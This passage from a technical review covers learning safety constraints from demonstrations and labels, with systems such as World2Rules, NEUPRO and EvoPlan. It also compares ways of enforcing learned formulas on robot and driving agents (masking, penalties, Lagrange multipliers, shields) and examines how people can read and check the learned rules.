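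The full method read and solved 95.5% of those puzzles, compared with 90.5% for the best alternative. On harder puzzles from another data set, without retraining, it scored 93.9% and the alternative 21.3%. After the program removed redundant constraints, the remaining 324 matched the true ones exactly. Sudoku suits the method, which Li and colleagues acknowledge favours exact counts and may overlook rules with "or". The solutions also contained ordinary digits, which probably helped prevent shortcuts. A network that read 3s as 7s would soon produce rows with two 7s.

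Another test was closer to learning from demonstrations. The program learned from street scenes labelled only with paths that a standard route planner had computed around the obstacles. Its paths hit an obstacle in 32.8% of cases on one data set and 57.8% on the other, compared with 28.3% and 52.9% for a reference system trained on labelled obstacles. Training without obstacle labels therefore raised the collision rate by only about five percentage points, but both systems were far from safe.

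The solver that applied the learned constraints was also slow, taking more than two hours for some inputs on a 20 by 20 grid. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) later removed the solver from training but still used it to solve problems afterwards. On picture Sudokus, its network was about 1% less accurate at reading digits than competing systems, which spoiled many grids because one misread digit makes the whole grid wrong. The network still learned the rules correctly, and the solver could use them to correct misread digits.

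### From accident reports to runway rules

More recent systems often start from pretrained models that can recognise objects or understand text. These systems don't have to discover symbols from scratch, but they have to deal with the pretrained model's mistakes. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) uses inductive logic programming to filter out such mistakes. It learns when two aircraft or vehicles on an airport's runways and taxiways are in danger of colliding.

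Aviation experts supply a fixed list of 13 predicates, such as landing_runway and cross_runway, and the system learns the rules. Its dangerous examples come from 300 incident reports and its safe ones from recordings of routine traffic. The recordings resemble demonstrations, but the incident reports also give it examples of violations, which demonstrations lack, so the system does not have to infer what pilots were avoiding.

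1. A language model turns each report into facts, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, does the same for routine traffic drawn on a picture of the airport. If the output is malformed or inconsistent, the model gets up to three attempts.
2. The system pairs each report with a routine scene and runs Popper, an ILP program, to find rules that separate the two. It discards pairs for which Popper finds none.
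3. It merges the remaining pairs one by one. A new pair stays only if Popper can find rules that classify everything accepted so far without error. If it can't, the system removes examples from the new pair until it can, or drops the pair.
4. It deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many dangerous examples as the rule with the widest coverage.

The final program has 15 rules. One of them, with the variables renamed, is:

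collision(A, B) if landing_runway(B, R) and cross_runway(A, R)

In words, there is a danger of collision if A crosses a runway on which B is landing.

The researchers tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 of them real incidents, with 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples. The F1 score was 94.0% for World2Rules, 70.4% for a language model that wrote rules directly from the reports, and 50.8% for ILP run once on all the extracted facts. In relative terms, World2Rules scored 34% higher than the language model and 85% higher than ILP. The "23.6% higher" and "43.2% higher" in the paper's abstract are differences in percentage points.

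World2Rules raised no false alarms and found 39 of the 44 dangerous examples (88.6%). The comparison with single-pass ILP is good evidence that the filtering helps, because both versions used the same predicates and search settings. The comparison with the language model is weaker evidence, because that model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and it did not receive the routine traffic.

The test also does not measure how well the predicates can be grounded in practice, because people wrote the facts for all 38 scenarios by hand. An airport would need a model to extract those facts from live data, and that model's mistakes would add to the five misses.

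Steps 3 and 4 may also filter out a rare type of accident, because it can look like an extraction error. Wang and colleagues prove that step 4 preserves "safety", meaning that the rules still never flag an accepted safe example. An empty set of rules would also meet this condition. The dangerous error in a warning system is a missed collision, and deleting rules can only make misses more likely.

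### Predicates from labels on whole rules

*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, a system that learns the predicates for safety rules written by experts. This reverses the division of labour in methods where experts define the predicates and the system learns the rules. The researchers argue that the responsible institution has to decide what to forbid. NEUPRO trains on single images rather than demonstrations, with each image labelled according to whether each relevant rule holds.

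For each image, the pretrained detector Grounding DINO finds the objects named in the rules. A small neural network then estimates the truth value of each predicate, such as 0.9 for holding(robot, scissors). The system multiplies the values of the conditions in a rule and combines the results for different objects with a smooth maximum. Both relaxations are common in rule networks. The system then compares the result with the label and uses the gradient to update the small network.

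Suppose a rule forbids holding a sharp object close to a person. The network gives 0.9 for "holding" and 0.4 for "close", and background knowledge states that scissors are sharp. The product is 0.36. If the example is labeled as a violation, training raises both values, but the gradient for "close" is more than twice as large, because the derivative of the product with respect to each value is the other value. This is usually sensible, but the label does not show which predicate was wrong, so shortcuts remain possible. Using the same predicate in several rules should reduce the risk.

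Ye and colleagues collected REASON, a data set of images of a real robot in seven kinds of situation. The table shows the share of scenes that each method classified correctly. The last column gives the best result from two vision-language models, with or without the rules in their instructions.

| Situation | NEUPRO | Ordinary classifier | Best vision-language result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
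| Cabinet | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Near | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Above | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Collision | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Close | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Pointing | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| All together | 0.92 | not tested | 0.55 |

The vision-language models had only 4 and 9 billion parameters, so their poor results do not show how well the best current models would do. The ordinary classifier learned each situation separately and output only "safe" or "unsafe". Its results were within four percentage points of NEUPRO's in four of the seven situations. NEUPRO's main advantage is that it uses the same set of predicates for every rule, and these predicates show why a scene is unsafe. They also remained accurate on new objects and in tasks not used for training.

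Another test placed different objects in the same position. A cup above a laptop counts as dangerous and a towel does not, and NEUPRO classified all such scenes correctly. One vision-language model, without the rules, got 96% of the soft objects right and none of the hard objects, so it labeled nearly everything safe.

There is less direct evidence about the grounding itself. NEUPRO was the most accurate method on all eight predicates the researchers checked, but they used only five test images for each. Despite the paper's title, the experiments measure recognition in still images, and no robot acted on the results. If Grounding DINO misses a person, NEUPRO has no information about that person and cannot report that the scissors are too close.

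### Language models that propose predicates

In both systems, people supply either the predicates or the rules that contain them. Several recent methods instead use language models to suggest new predicates from demonstrations. These methods differ mainly in how they check the suggestions.

Kamale and Berenson (2026), in *PDDL-ART*, give a vision-language model one recorded demonstration, a short description of the task and a list of action names. The model writes a set of predicates and, for each action, its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects. The system then runs a series of checks and returns any error to the model for correction:

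1. A parser checks the syntax.
2. A planner tries to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
3. The model compares its description of the starting situation with the first image.
4. It compares the plan with the task description.
5. A simulated robot carries out the plan.
6. The model evaluates the preconditions and effects in the robot's run and in the matching part of the demonstration, and looks for differences. It can use tools to measure distances and to recall earlier facts.

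The second check catches an error in an oil-change task. The oil cap is fastened at both the start and the end, so with the predicate "fastened" alone, the goal can already be true at the start and the planner returns an empty plan. The model has to invent a predicate such as "opened once".

Kamale and Berenson ran six tasks ten times each. With the stronger of two models, the plan matched the demonstrated task in 55% of runs without any checks, 77% with the first four checks and 93% with all six. The best alternative, in which a model listed the actions directly, reached 78%. With the first four checks, the planner found a plan in 97% of runs, so in 20% of runs the predicates produced a workable plan for the wrong task. The last two checks removed most of these errors, but Kamale and Berenson warn that the model can hallucinate while evaluating predicates and damage a correct description.

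UniPred (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*) relies more on the recordings. A language model proposes a predicate and specifies which actions make it true or false. For example, "holding" should become true when the robot picks up a toy and stay unchanged when it pushes a box. UniPred then trains a neural classifier to detect a property of the scene that changes in this way. If the classifier does badly on recordings kept aside for testing, the language model uses the score to revise its proposal. Once predicates pass this test, the system selects those that help a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans efficiently. *ExoPredicator* (2025) applies a similar planning test to predicates proposed by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

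These checks tie each predicate to the data, but they cannot distinguish two properties that always change together. If every grasp in the recordings succeeds, a classifier for "holding a toy" may detect only that the gripper is closed. This error would appear only when the robot closes its gripper and misses the toy.

Other researchers use language models to extend inductive logic programming (ILP). In *ADVENT* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues prompted models to invent predicates for nine poker hands, disguised as trains so that the models could not rely on knowledge of poker. The input was labelled examples, not demonstrations. ILP alone learned none of the nine in this format. With the invented predicates, it found the correct rule in 58% of trials. This rose to 73% when the models critiqued their own suggestions, and to 80% when Prolog ran each predicate on examples and the models received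 the results.

Prolog can test whether a predicate separates the examples, but not whether the model found it in the data or guessed it from familiar names. Given the predicates "pedestrian" and "stop", a language model could write a sensible traffic rule without using any of the recordings. The rule might be right, but it would not be evidence of what these experts were avoiding. *ALBI* (2026), in which a language model proposes whole rules and Prolog verifies them, tests for such guessing by replacing the predicates' names with meaningless ones.

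| System | What people supply | What the system learns | Are demonstrations the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | form of the constraints | symbols and constraints | no, images with solutions or computed paths |
| World2Rules | predicates | rules | partly, routine traffic plus incident reports |
| NEUPRO | rules and labels | predicates | no |
| PDDL-ART | action names and a task description | predicates, preconditions and effects | yes, one |
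| UniPred | actions and some predicates | further predicates, preconditions and effects | yes |
| ADVENT | basic predicates and labelled examples | further predicates and rules | no |

The two systems in the table that learn from expert demonstrations produce descriptions for planning rather than constraints. A precondition such as "the gripper must be empty" describes when an action can work, whereas a constraint forbids actions that would work. To learn constraints, a program could use the proposed predicates to describe the state-action pairs that constraint inference marks as forbidden, and then search for a rule. Methods exist for each step, but none of these systems combines them.

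## Making an agent obey a learned formula

A learned formula has no effect on an agent until a program uses it to train the agent or to check its actions. Even then, the agent can break the true rule by violating the formula or by obeying a formula that is wrong.

Suppose somebody who knows the true rule examines 1,000 drives. In 80 of them the agent violated the learned formula, and in another 50 it obeyed the formula but broke the true rule. At most 130 drives broke the true rule. The number may be lower, because a formula that is too strict also forbids harmless behaviour. In general:

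P(true rule broken) ≤ P(formula violated) + P(formula obeyed but true rule broken)

Enforcement can reduce only the first term. It may increase the second, because if the agent has to drive differently in the 80 cases, some of the new drives may obey the formula but still break the true rule.

In the peg-insertion task of *ILCL*, the first term was probably the larger one, since agents broke the true rule far more often than did trajectories that fully obeyed the learned formula. The Safety Gym experiments suggest the same. Agents that Baert and colleagues trained with learned formulas had about the same true cost as experts trained with the true constraint, so much of that cost came from the training method or budget that both groups shared.

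### Five ways to use a formula

| Method | When it acts | What it guarantees about the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Removing forbidden actions | before the agent chooses | no violations, if the model is right and a permitted action always exists |
| Fixed penalty | during training | nothing |
| Lagrange multiplier | during training | average violations within the budget, if training converges |
| Output layer | inside the network | the output satisfies a formula about outputs |
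| Shield | after the agent chooses | same as removing actions |

Masking removes forbidden actions by setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest. If a car would accelerate, keep its speed or brake with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the formula forbids accelerating, the last two become 0.6 and 0.4. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a safety guarantee requires that the agent start in a safe state, that the model used for checking cover everything the real system might do, and that every permitted action lead to a state that has another permitted action. Checking only the next step is not enough, because by then it may be too late to brake.

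A fixed penalty subtracts a set amount from the reward for each violation. This suits rules that should sometimes give way, as in Symplex's graded penalties, but it is a poor way to impose a strict limit. Sometimes no penalty produces the right behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose among three driving styles, and the budget allows two violations per journey:

| Style | Reward | Violations | Reward after a penalty of w per violation |
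|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| moderate | 6 | 2 | 6 − 2w |
| fast | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4w |

The moderate style has the highest reward within the budget, but no value of w gives it the highest score. With w below 1.25 the agent drives fast, and with w above 1.25 it drives cautiously. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in a small mathematical example. They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. With each of the 20 penalties they tried, the classifier either missed the target or overshot it by at least five percentage points.

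Training on penalties alone fails in another way. *RLVP* (2026) reports that without a reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing.

### The Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty that changes during training. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost. After each round, the program compares the average cost C with the budget d and updates λ, using a step size α:

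new λ = max(0, λ + α(C − d))

In this invented example, the cost is the number of steps per journey that violate the formula, the budget is 2 and α is 0.1.

| Round | λ | Average violations | Excess over the budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1 | −1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |

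At first the agent ignores the formula because violations carry no penalty. By round 4 it is more cautious than the budget requires, so λ falls, and in round 6 the violations exceed the budget again.

With a step size of zero, λ never changes and the method becomes a fixed penalty. Other step sizes affect how quickly λ settles but don't change the budget the agent aims for. This makes the step size easier to choose than a penalty. In the classifier test, Ramirez and colleagues reached the 70% target with 15 of 20 step sizes.

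The multiplier can also reveal a bad formula. If λ never stops growing, the agent probably cannot satisfy the constraint, perhaps because the learned rule is too strict. This signal is less clear with a budget of zero, because the excess is then never negative. As a result, λ cannot fall, and every random violation during training raises it.

Oscillations like the one in the table are a known weakness. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that λ is a running sum of past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. Their method estimates disturbances from recent costs and tightens the budget gradually, which reduced violations by up to 74% on standard tasks.

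Even when λ settles, the guarantee covers only the average, so single journeys can still exceed the budget.

### Layers that allow only permitted outputs

A network can enforce the formula in its output layer. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a layer that gives zero probability to every output that violates the formula, but it becomes too slow on large problems. The layer in *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) is faster because it only guarantees that the most probable output satisfies the formula. When there are several outputs, it fixes them one at a time and works out which values the earlier choices still allow. On 30-by-30 maps from a computer game, it always produced a valid path, while exact methods ran out of time and approximate ones produced valid paths in less than 7% of cases.

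In reinforcement learning, an agent that uses the faster layer can still break the formula during training. Suppose the formula requires braking, and the network gives braking a probability of 0.3, keeping speed 0.5 and accelerating 0.2. With a margin of 0.01, the layer changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. Braking is now the most probable action, so an agent that always takes the most probable action obeys the formula. But during training, agents usually choose actions at random according to their probabilities, and this one would break the formula 59.5% of the time.

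Both layers handle formulas about the network's outputs, but a rule such as "keep a gap of 25 metres" concerns the result of an action, so a model must first predict which actions lead to that result. Learned rules about speed and distance also involve continuous quantities, and *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends Ahmed and colleagues' approach to such quantities.

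### Shields, and a comparison on one task

A shield leaves the policy unchanged. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes it as a monitor that treats the policy as a black box and overrides an action only if that action would lead to a violation. The replacement can be a random permitted action, a prepared emergency manoeuvre or the permitted action closest to the original (projection). In tests on a pendulum and a simulated drone, Krasowski and colleagues found that masking, projection and other replacements all kept the agents safe. Replacements other than projection gave the best average performance. Adding a penalty each time the safety check intervened improved training further.

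In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed penalty, a multiplier and projection on the same task, heating and cooling simulated buildings. The written rule was to keep every room within a temperature range. The total loss in the table combines discomfort, energy costs and carbon emissions. All figures are in thousandths per step, and lower is better.

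| Method | Discomfort, 50,000 steps | Discomfort, 3 million steps | Total loss, 50,000 steps | Total loss, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 21.2 | 92.3 | 47.1 |
| Multiplier | 21.3 | 1.6 | 93.2 | 28.0 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 61.4 | 57.2 |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start, which matters when violations during training are harmful. With the multiplier, the agent learned the rule slowly but ended with the lowest total loss. With the fixed penalty, it never learned to follow the rule, although breaking the rule led to about four times as much loss as keeping it.

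With projection, the total loss fell to 40.0 after 1.2 million steps and then rose again. The researchers did not find the cause, but they suspect that the agent learned as if the building had received its proposed actions instead of the corrected ones. The long-term figures come from only two runs per method.

### How EvoPlan finds its rules

Most recent methods that learn a formula from demonstrations, such as ILCL and Symplex, enforce it during training. Shields, which restrict an agent's actions, more often use formulas that people have written. For example, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses given temporal formulas to shield an agent throughout training. *EvoPlan* instead uses its learned formula to shield existing policies.

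Its driving rules come from nuPlan, and its pavement rules come from SCAND, which contains recordings of people steering robots by remote control among pedestrians. The program creates its negative examples by altering the recordings. Ten procedures introduce faults such as speeding, following too closely or running a red light, and a language model adds one more change to each clip. The procedures specify whether a higher or lower value of each measurement is worse (a smaller distance is worse, for example), but not the limit itself.

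A language model then proposes and edits formulas, and an evolutionary search keeps those with the highest scores. With a and b as fixed weights, the score is:

average robustness on the recordings − a × average of max(0, robustness) on the altered recordings − b × complexity

The first term favours loose limits, which the recordings satisfy by a wide margin, while the second favours limits strict enough to exclude the altered recordings.

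The pavement formula has 17 clauses, all of which must hold at every step:

| Subject | Clauses | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own motion | 6 | upper limits on speed, acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk, turning rate and steering command |
| Anything nearby | 7 | at least 0.505 m clear in front, 0.5 m on the left, 0.5 m on the right, 0.483 m behind and 0.483 m in any direction; at least 0.452 s to a collision; at least three people nearby or 0.6 m clear in any direction |
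| Pedestrians | 4 | at least 0.5 m away; at least 0.5 m away if ahead; at least 0.422 s to a collision; approach speed of at most 5 |

The most interesting clause is the one about three people, which lets the robot come within about half a metre in a crowd, though it must stay 0.6 metres from everything on a quiet pavement. People might well write the same exception. The search could have used time windows, but none of the 17 clauses has one, so a DNF would have been enough.

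Varying the size of the alterations to the recordings 16-fold moved the limits by a median of only 0.6%. The choice of alterations mattered much more. When the researchers left out all the alterations to speed and similar measurements, the formula kept only 10% of the improvement in detection that those alterations had brought. When they left out the alterations to crowd density, it kept 4%. People therefore don't have to know the limits, but they do have to think of most kinds of bad behaviour in advance.

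The pavement formula also raises false alarms and misses collisions. It rejects about 22% of the demonstrations, although the method assumes they are all acceptable. In a separate simulator, it flagged only 51.8% of 1,696 collisions with people, and it also flagged 22.3% of 2,599 moments without a collision. In nearly half of the collisions, then, the robot obeyed the formula and harm still occurred, which is the second source of failure.

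### Looking five steps ahead

At each step, the policy proposes to stop, go forward, turn left or turn right. The shield predicts the result and overrides the action if the action would violate the formula at the next step and the robot is due to come within 1 metre of a person or obstacle during the next five steps. The shield therefore does not enforce the whole formula. For example, it does not stop a robot from breaking the speed limit in an empty street.

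To find a replacement, the shield predicts five steps for each of the four actions, assuming that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. It then compares the robustness of the predicted paths. Suppose the smallest margin in each case comes from the rule about staying 0.5 metres from pedestrians:

| Action | Closest predicted distance (m) | Robustness | Policy's probability | Score with α = 0.05 |
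|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| stop | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| left | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| right | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.17 |

If the shield used robustness alone, it would choose to turn left. The last column adds α times the logarithm of the action's probability under the policy, where α is the weight of this term, not the multiplier's step size. With this term, the shield chooses to stop, which is also safe and much more likely under the policy. The term matters for policies with memory, because an action that the policy would hardly ever choose leaves it in a situation unlike those in its training.

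An early version of the shield checked only the next step and the area in front. It missed people approaching from the side, who caused 65% of the remaining collisions.

### Fewer collisions, but no more arrivals

The researchers tested the pavement formula on two navigation policies in 1,839 simulated episodes each. One policy, PointNav, is a pretrained network with a memory, and the other is a small memoryless network that imitates PointNav. An episode counts as a success if the robot reaches its goal without hitting anyone.

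| Policy | Shield | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav | off | 58.7% | 38.1% | 3.2% |
| PointNav | on | 57.6% | 18.5% | 23.9% |
| Small network | off | 32.1% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Small network | on | 32.7% | 5.2% | 62.1% |

The shield prevented many collisions without significantly changing the robots' success rate. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that other failures rose by about as much as collisions fell. This is still a clear improvement in safety, and it is good evidence that a learned formula can make an existing policy safer without retraining.

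The shield worked best on collisions that the robot could have avoided by stopping, which fell by 82% for PointNav and 93% for the small network. Collisions with people who crossed the robot's path from the side or behind fell by 35% and 76%, respectively.

In the driving test, the shield applied the rules from nuPlan to a policy based on a vision-language model. With α = 0, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3, while completed routes fell from 32 to 30. The other five settings of α resulted in between 4 and 9 collisions, with no clear trend, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

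### When every action is forbidden

If a person walks up to within half a metre of a stationary robot, the robot violates the pavement formula whatever it does. According to Krasowski and colleagues, developers often weaken formal safety rules so that violations caused by others do not count against the agent. The pavement formula has no such exception.

Each system needs a fallback for these cases:

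- EvoPlan's shield carries out the action with the best score, even if that action also violates the formula.
- EvoPlan can also plan its own routes. In that case it refuses to carry out a route that violates the formula and looks for another.
- In the heating experiment of Chen and colleagues, the projection method applied the agent's original action unchanged. This removes the protection exactly when the situation is most difficult.
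- Some of the methods that Krasowski and colleagues describe keep a safe plan from the previous step and follow it if they can't find a new one.

Only the last option can preserve a guarantee, and it requires a plan that ends in a state where the agent can stay safe indefinitely. An agent that refuses to move can still be unsafe. In one of EvoPlan's five simulated factory missions, a dense group of pedestrians kept the robot from finding a permitted route in time, and it hit somebody. The robot had no collisions with 10 pedestrians in the factory, but about 2.5 per run with 50.

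A shield can allow an unsafe action if its prediction is wrong, even when the formula is correct and a safe action exists. If somebody walking beside the robot suddenly turns towards it, EvoPlan's constant-speed prediction will still show them staying apart, and the shield may let the robot go forward. Guaranteeing safety would require checking every movement the person could plausibly make. This would forbid many more actions and make it harder for the robot to get through a crowd.

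The simulator also gave the pavement shield everyone's exact position, whereas a real robot has to estimate positions from its sensors. The researchers ran their planning system on a real robot, but a fixed distance limit of 1 metre, rather than the learned formula, triggered its changes of route. In one run, the robot and a person came within about 2.5 centimetres of each other without touching.

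## What people can check in a learned rule

Researchers who learn constraints as formulas usually give interpretability as the reason. The word covers four separate properties:

- A person can read the rule and work out what it permits.
- The rule matches what the system enforces.
- A solver, which is a program that reasons about formulas, can answer questions about the rule.
- A person can edit the rule and so change what the agent does.

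A rule can have some of these properties without the others. Baert and colleagues extracted the rule "x < 10.9 and y > 7.6" from their rule network. It is easy to read, query and edit, but they did not train an agent on it, so there was no system for it to match. Most learned rules are much longer than this one.

### Reading the motorway formula

The formula that Baert and colleagues learned from the highD recordings of German motorways is a better test, because the data came from real drivers. Baert prints it in his thesis. It has 15 clauses, and a car breaks the rule if any of them is true. Eight clauses are single tests, with speeds in metres per second and distances in metres:

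- forward speed < 20.67, or > 47.47
- sideways speed < −0.95, or > 0.96
- distance to the vehicle ahead < 18.83
- distance to the vehicle behind < 18.83
- distance to the left road edge < 4.42
- distance to the right road edge < 2.02

The other seven clauses contain seven or nine tests each. This is the last one, with words in place of the symbols:

(sideways speed from −0.95 to 0.96) and (right edge from 2.02 to 4.65) and (vehicle behind in the left lane from 325.83 to 500) and (vehicle behind in the same lane from 219.6 to 500) and (vehicle ahead in the left lane > 344.91)

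The short clauses are easy to read, and one of them is clearly wrong. It requires a speed of at least 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 km/h, so a car that slows down for a traffic jam breaks the rule. Any driver can see this after converting the units. In a neural network, the same error would be hidden among thousands of weights until somebody tested the network at low speed.

But a reader can see a clause without noticing what follows from it. Baert and colleagues describe this clause only as a minimum speed and do not mention traffic jams. They instead call the last clause debatable, because it makes the car move to the left.

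People need information outside the formula to interpret some clauses. A motorway lane is usually less than 4 metres wide, so a minimum distance of 4.42 metres from the left road edge looks like a ban on the leftmost lane, but whether it is depends on where the software places the edge.

### Asking a solver

A solver takes a set of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that no such values exist. To check whether the motorway formula ever lets a car stand still, a person asks the solver for values where the speed is zero and all 15 clauses are false. No such values exist, so the formula never lets a car stand still. The table gives this and three other answers that follow from the printed formula.

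| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May a car ever stand still? | no | minimum speed |
| May a car with no other vehicle in range drive within 4.65 m of the right edge? | no | the last clause, or one of the single tests |
| May a car drive at 160 km/h, 20 m behind the vehicle ahead? | yes, for example 5 m from the right edge with an empty left lane | the minimum gap there is 18.83 m at any speed |
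| Can another driver make the car break the rule? | yes | by coming within 18.83 m from behind |

The third answer is the most worrying because a car at 160 km/h covers 20 metres in less than half a second. The formula permits a 20-metre gap at that speed because the one-class tree splits on one measurement at a time and never linked the gap to the speed. A person reading the formula could easily miss the problem, since they would have to notice that a clause is missing.

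When a solver answers "no", it has proved that answer for every combination of values, whereas a simulation tests only a sample. The second answer, for example, holds at every speed. Solvers can also check neural networks, but a formula made of simple comparisons is far easier to check.

A person has to decide what to ask the solver and judge whether the answer is acceptable. For example, the solver can prove that the formula forbids standing still, but a person has to know that cars sometimes must. The solver also cannot detect a faulty sensor, because it treats each distance as a given number.

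### Habits and obligations

The minimum speed of 74 km/h is probably a habit that the method turned into a rule. For each measurement, Baert and colleagues add two clauses that forbid values below the lowest or above the highest in the demonstrations, so the limit may just be the lowest speed in the recordings they used. Drivers were not required to go that fast, but traffic was moving and they had no reason to go slower.

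A useful test is whether a driver who did the opposite would be doing something wrong. The clauses give different results:

- Keeping away from the right road edge is close to a real obligation, since a car that gets too near may leave the road.
- Limiting sideways speed to about 1 metre per second is a habit. A driver who swerves around a fallen ladder may need to move faster.
- Keeping a gap to the vehicle ahead is an obligation, but the formula gives it the wrong form, because the safe gap depends on speed.
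- The gap to the vehicle behind is mostly up to the driver of that vehicle. An agent that incurs a cost when somebody follows too closely may learn to speed up.
- The last clause reverses an obligation. German law generally requires drivers to keep right, but the formula forbids the right-hand lane to a car that has the road to itself.

The recordings alone cannot settle these questions. Adding recordings of traffic jams would remove the minimum speed from the learned rule, but it would not show whether drivers keep right out of duty or preference. The comparison with a reward-seeking agent helps only if the agent breaks a clause because doing so earns more reward. Baert and colleagues pruned clauses that their agent seldom violated but kept the minimum speed, so the agent must have driven below it in at least one check in 1,000. A half-trained agent may do that simply because it drives badly.

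The knowledge needed to tell habits from obligations is mostly in traffic law and in people's heads. The best argument for a readable formula is that someone who has this knowledge can use it to check the formula.

### Editing the formula

Suppose a reviewer deletes the minimum speed so that cars can queue. A car stopped in the right-hand lane, with other vehicles 5 metres ahead, behind and to the left, would still break three clauses. Two set minimum gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind. The third has nine tests and requires a gap of 26.81 metres when there is traffic in the left lane. Counting the minimum speed, the reviewer would have to change four of the 15 clauses, and would probably need a solver to find them all.

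A better edit would replace "distance to the vehicle ahead < 18.83" with:

distance to the vehicle ahead < 1.8 × forward speed

This is the earlier rule that the gap in metres must exceed half the speed in km/h. It removes one cause of the ban on queuing, where the learned rule was too strict, and requires a gap of more than 80 metres at 160 km/h, where it was too lenient. A person can write this clause in a few seconds, although the tree could not have learned it.

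A developer can add a hand-written rule, such as a speed limit, on top of any learned constraint, even an unreadable one such as a neural network. Readability matters more when the learned rule is too strict, because someone has to find the part to remove. Some methods let the user reject a proposed rule during learning, as the ILP system behind Symplex does.

An edit to a formula in a shield takes effect immediately, but an edit to a formula used as a training cost doesn't change the agent's behaviour until someone retrains the agent.

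### The formula the agent learned from

Baert and colleagues pruned the motorway formula after training, so the agent also incurred costs for breaking clauses that the printed version omits. Someone who approves the printed version has not seen everything that shaped the agent's behaviour. Even the full formula would not describe that behaviour exactly, because the training method limits only the average cost of breaking clauses.

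Even before any agent is involved, the formula extracted from a rule network may also disagree with the network if the temperature is too high. In each case, developers can improve the match by making the system use the exact formula that people approved, either in a new round of training or in a shield. They then have to test the system again.

### A misplaced bracket

The formula that *ILCL* learned for its first navigation task is much shorter than the motorway formula but harder to read correctly. The robot must always avoid red, and must avoid blue until it reaches green. With each colour standing for the distance to the nearest area of that colour, the true rule is:

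(always red > 0.2) and (blue > 0.25 until green < 0.08)

The learned formula is:

((always red > 0.205) and blue > 0.267) until green < 0.081

The thresholds are almost right, but the condition about red is now inside the "until". The effect depends on which definition of "until" the software uses. Under the usual one, which *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* also uses, the first condition has to hold only before the second becomes true. A robot that starts in green therefore satisfies the formula at once and may drive through red for the rest of the run.

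If the robot starts outside green, the first condition must hold at step 0. "Always red > 0.205" then covers the whole run, including the steps after the robot reaches green. The table compares three runs. Its last column uses the stricter definition from STLCG++, which also covers the step when the robot reaches green.

| Run | True rule | Learned formula, usual "until" | Learned formula, stricter "until" |
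|---|---|---|---|
| starts outside green, enters red, reaches green | broken | broken | broken |
| starts outside green, reaches green, enters red | broken | broken | broken |
| starts in green, enters red | broken | obeyed | broken |

A natural translation would be "stay away from red and blue until you reach green". Most people would wrongly conclude from this that the robot may enter red in the second run. They would be right about the third run under the usual definition, but only by accident.

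This difference changes the formula's meaning, though the paper describes the differences between its learned and true formulas as syntactic variations. The learned formula for the second navigation task has a similar problem. A robot that starts in red satisfies it without ever visiting green or blue, although the true rule requires all three.

At least two things could explain why the search did not correct the bracket. First, if few training runs began in green, the trajectories hardly distinguished the two formulas. The size penalty is also the same for both, because the formulas have the same number of parts. Second, the search requires every part of a formula except the outermost to lie inside a temporal operator. Taken literally, this requirement excludes the true rule, whose outermost operator is "and".

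The 1.3% violation rate among trajectories that obeyed this formula depends on how often robots start in green areas. In a warehouse where every robot starts the day at a green charging station, the formula would give no protection from red areas. A solver given the learned formula and the true one would find the difference immediately, but in practice nobody has the true formula, so a person has to notice the problem.

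### How well people judge formulas

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can check a rule written in signal temporal logic. They showed 62 adults a grid for a game of capture the flag and a formula that limited the robots' plans. Participants had to decide whether all plans that obeyed the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. Each person judged 30 cases after a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, and earned more for correct answers.

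Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

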